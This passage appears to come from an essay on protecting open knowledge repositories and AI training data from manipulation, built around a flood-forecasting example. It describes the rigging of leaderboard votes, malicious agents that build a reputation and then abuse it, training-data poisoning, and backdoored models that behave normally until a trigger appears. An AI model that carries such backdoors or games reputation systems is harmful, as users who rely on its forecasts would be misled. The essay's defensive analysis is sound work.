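Crowds also influence which AI models people choose. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2025, Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed in an offline simulation that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, because an attacker could identify the model behind an answer with more than 95 percent accuracy. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defences.

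Also in 2025, Min, Pang and colleagues replayed about 1.7 million past votes and found that adding hundreds more could raise a model's rank. The large number of honest votes offers little protection because a rank depends on the margin between neighbouring models, which may be very small. Likewise, the landowner has to overcome only the margin among the keepers.

AI agents may soon maintain shared knowledge bases much as Wikipedia's editors maintain articles. Johnson (2026) proposes rules for this in *Deliberative Curation*. An entry is accepted if no established agent objects within a few hours. An objection leads to a vote, with an optional discussion first. Votes from agents with better records count for more, and all votes stay hidden until voting ends. If the result is unclear, it goes to an arbitrator.

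Johnson simulated part of this with 100 agents and 1,000 entries, half of them good. The table gives the share of accepted entries that were good.

| Rule | 40% honest, 10% malicious | 25% honest, 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson's protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| One high-reputation agent decides | 69.0% | 62.1% |
| Accept everything | 50.9% | 43.0% |

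The remaining agents were lazy, broken, opportunistic or inclined to follow whoever had the highest reputation. Hiding votes helped most. Without it, the protocol's figures fell by more than 8 percentage points because followers could copy a respected agent. Reputation weights added 3.2 points in the milder case and 6.9 in the harsher one, which supports premise 3 fairly well. Even so, nearly one in five accepted entries fell below the quality threshold.

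The simulation left out automatic acceptance, which Johnson expects to handle most entries. The landowner would benefit most from this step, since an entry about an obscure levee may attract no objection simply because nobody reads it. Other agents could then cite it as an accepted source. The simulation also left out arbitration, real language models and coordinated Sybil attacks. The design included penalties and limits on repeated disputes, but they were never triggered.

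Johnson acknowledges that the argument that honest agents will come to dominate is circular. The reputation system rewards agents for agreeing with the weighted majority, so it strengthens honest agents only if they already hold most of the weight. New accounts start with very little weight, but Johnson concedes that enough of them could still outweigh the trusted members.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) use agreement in a similar way in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*. Evaluator programs in their network score answers from 0 to 10 and gain trust when their scores are close to the combined score. An evaluator that is always 3 points away still gains trust, though more slowly than one that agrees, and the two count equally once both reach the maximum weight. Tian and colleagues, who work for a company that builds such networks, found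 that medians and trimmed means resisted manipulation better than simple averages.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to catch agents that build a good record and then abuse it. The system combines several agents' answers to the same question. It checks each new answer with a small language model and a detector for suspicious behaviour, so a good record does not guarantee influence. It also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model.

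In tests with ten agents, three of them hostile, MiniRep averaged 61.95 percent on competition mathematics, compared with 54.37 percent for the best of seven other methods. Its lead was almost as large with no attack (66.75 percent against 59.25), so most of the gain seems to come from choosing better answers whether or not there is an attack. On a programming test, its lead under attack was only 0.23 points. When hostile agents first built a reputation on that test and then attacked, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight settings and tied in two.

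Zhang and colleagues assume that agents keep the same identity and that the system can identify which ones share a model, but an open repository can guarantee neither. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a checker can find an error by working through the problem, but cannot tell by reading whether a keeper visited the levee.

### What a safer repository would require

The repository has to record where each report came from so that it can later discount or remove it. Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple version of this for image collections, in which the maintainer publishes a digital fingerprint of each file and users discard any file that no longer matches. This reliably catches substituted files, but it also rejects legitimate ones that someone has only resized. Of 2.9 million pictures from one collection that were still online after five years, only 1.1 million matched.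 Detailed records may also put off people who need anonymity, such as one of the landowner's employees who knows that the levee is weak.

Provenance labels can become triggers. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest removing or standardising marks that identify a source before mixing data from several sources, though they have not tested this as a defence. A repository could still record where its data came from by keeping that record in a separate file, outside the training text.

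Once provenance is recorded, the repository can limit the influence of any one original observation. Under Bara's formula for reports that share a source, forty readings of one gauge should count for slightly less than two independent reports if the gauge's own error is as large as each reader's.

Because the landowner could invent gauges, the repository also has to control who can register one, which excludes a resident with a home-made gauge until someone vouches for it. Limiting the combined influence of agents that share an underlying model, as MiniRep does, also restricts honest contributors. A thousand honest agents that use the most popular language model would together have only as much influence as a few agents.

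Reputation systems also need measurements that contributors cannot alter. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, trained a shared image classifier on 1,000 machines without a central trusted dataset, though they still needed 5,000 public reference images. After each round, at least three machines test each contributor's update on some of those images, and contributors earn reputation for updates that improve accuracy. With a fifth of the machines hostile, the classifier came within half a percentage point of the accuracy of a system with a trusted central dataset. Against 300 fake machines, the network correctly decided whether to accept a model 84.2 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent when votes were weighted by computing power and 47.6 percent when they were weighted by financial stake.

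Testing a model on reference data would probably miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears. For a flood repository, the reference data would come from a few gauges that the town owns, guards and reads itself. Anyone could see the readings, but only the town could enter them, so everyone else would have to trust the town. Contributors whose claims no gauge can test could not earn influence from these measurements.

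Delaying the use of new material gives people time to find errors. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if Wikipedia delayed its copies by a day, editors could catch 90 percent of the edits they eventually revert, compared with 50 percent in five minutes. Wikipedia would have to let only trusted moderators make corrections during that day, because attackers would otherwise use it to delete good edits. The estimate excludes errors that nobody notices, and a delay would do little against a careful hoax. Jia and colleagues delay new participants as well as new data, barring new identities from coordinating and from important votes for 100 rounds.

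A day's delay matters little for training data, because a model typically takes months to prepare, but it could be disastrous for a resident who sees water coming through the levee at night. The repository could show her report at once, marked as unconfirmed, and still wait for a second observation before changing the forecast. A chatbot that repeats the report would have to include that label.

The repository can't afford human review of every upload, so it has to choose which ones to check. Suppose one upload in 10,000 would cause a serious error if nobody checked it. If an error about the levee costs the town $10 million, each levee upload carries an expected loss of $1,000, well above the cost of an hour of an engineer's time. A routine gauge reading that could do $100 of damage carries an expected loss of one cent. An attacker can fill the review queue with plausible uploads, and limiting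 uploads per newcomer would delay honest newcomers too. Reviewers should also test models trained on the data, because Clarke's number lists would look harmless to anyone who read them.

### Open uploads or vetted experts

A town could avoid many of these problems by letting only vetted experts contribute. Forty fake accounts would be useless if the town met each contributor before giving them an account. The town could also check the provenance of contributions more easily, and an expert who lied would risk their career rather than just a pseudonym. This is the safer starting point for a model used to decide whether to evacuate people.

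The main danger is *capture*, where an outside interest gains control of the experts or of whoever appoints them. Suppose nine experts decide by majority, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of coming under the landowner's influence. The probability that he controls at least five of them is 0.09 percent. If one official appoints all nine and has a 10 percent chance of coming under his influence, that probability may be as high as 10 percent. Vetting verifies that the experts are nine different people, but it does not make their judgements independent.

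Capture of a closed repository is also harder to correct from outside. The administrators who took over Croatian Wikipedia kept control for years, even though the page histories were public and anybody could open an account. In a closed repository, the people who notice the problem may have nowhere to publish their own readings. Experts may also make the same mistakes, especially if they trained in the same place or use the same software. In Johnson's simulation, one high-reputation agent did worse than a majority vote, but that is weak evidence about real experts because the simulated agent had no special knowledge.

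For most purposes, it would be better to let anyone upload and have a vetted panel decide what affects the default forecast. The town should appoint the panel through several independent bodies, publish its decisions and keep rejected entries visible. Users who distrust the panel could then choose another that works from the same record. This preserves Kaufmann and Leventov's idea of keeping rival models side by side, but most users would probably never change the default, so attackers would still have reason to try to control the official panel.

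The separation must also hold when developers copy the repository. A developer who downloads all of it to train a language model may give a rejected entry the same weight as an approved one. The repository should publish reviewed copies for training and keep unreviewed entries in a separate collection that it asks automated downloaders to skip. Some developers will ignore the request, and the experiments with 250 documents suggest that even a small number of unreviewed entries in the training data could matter.
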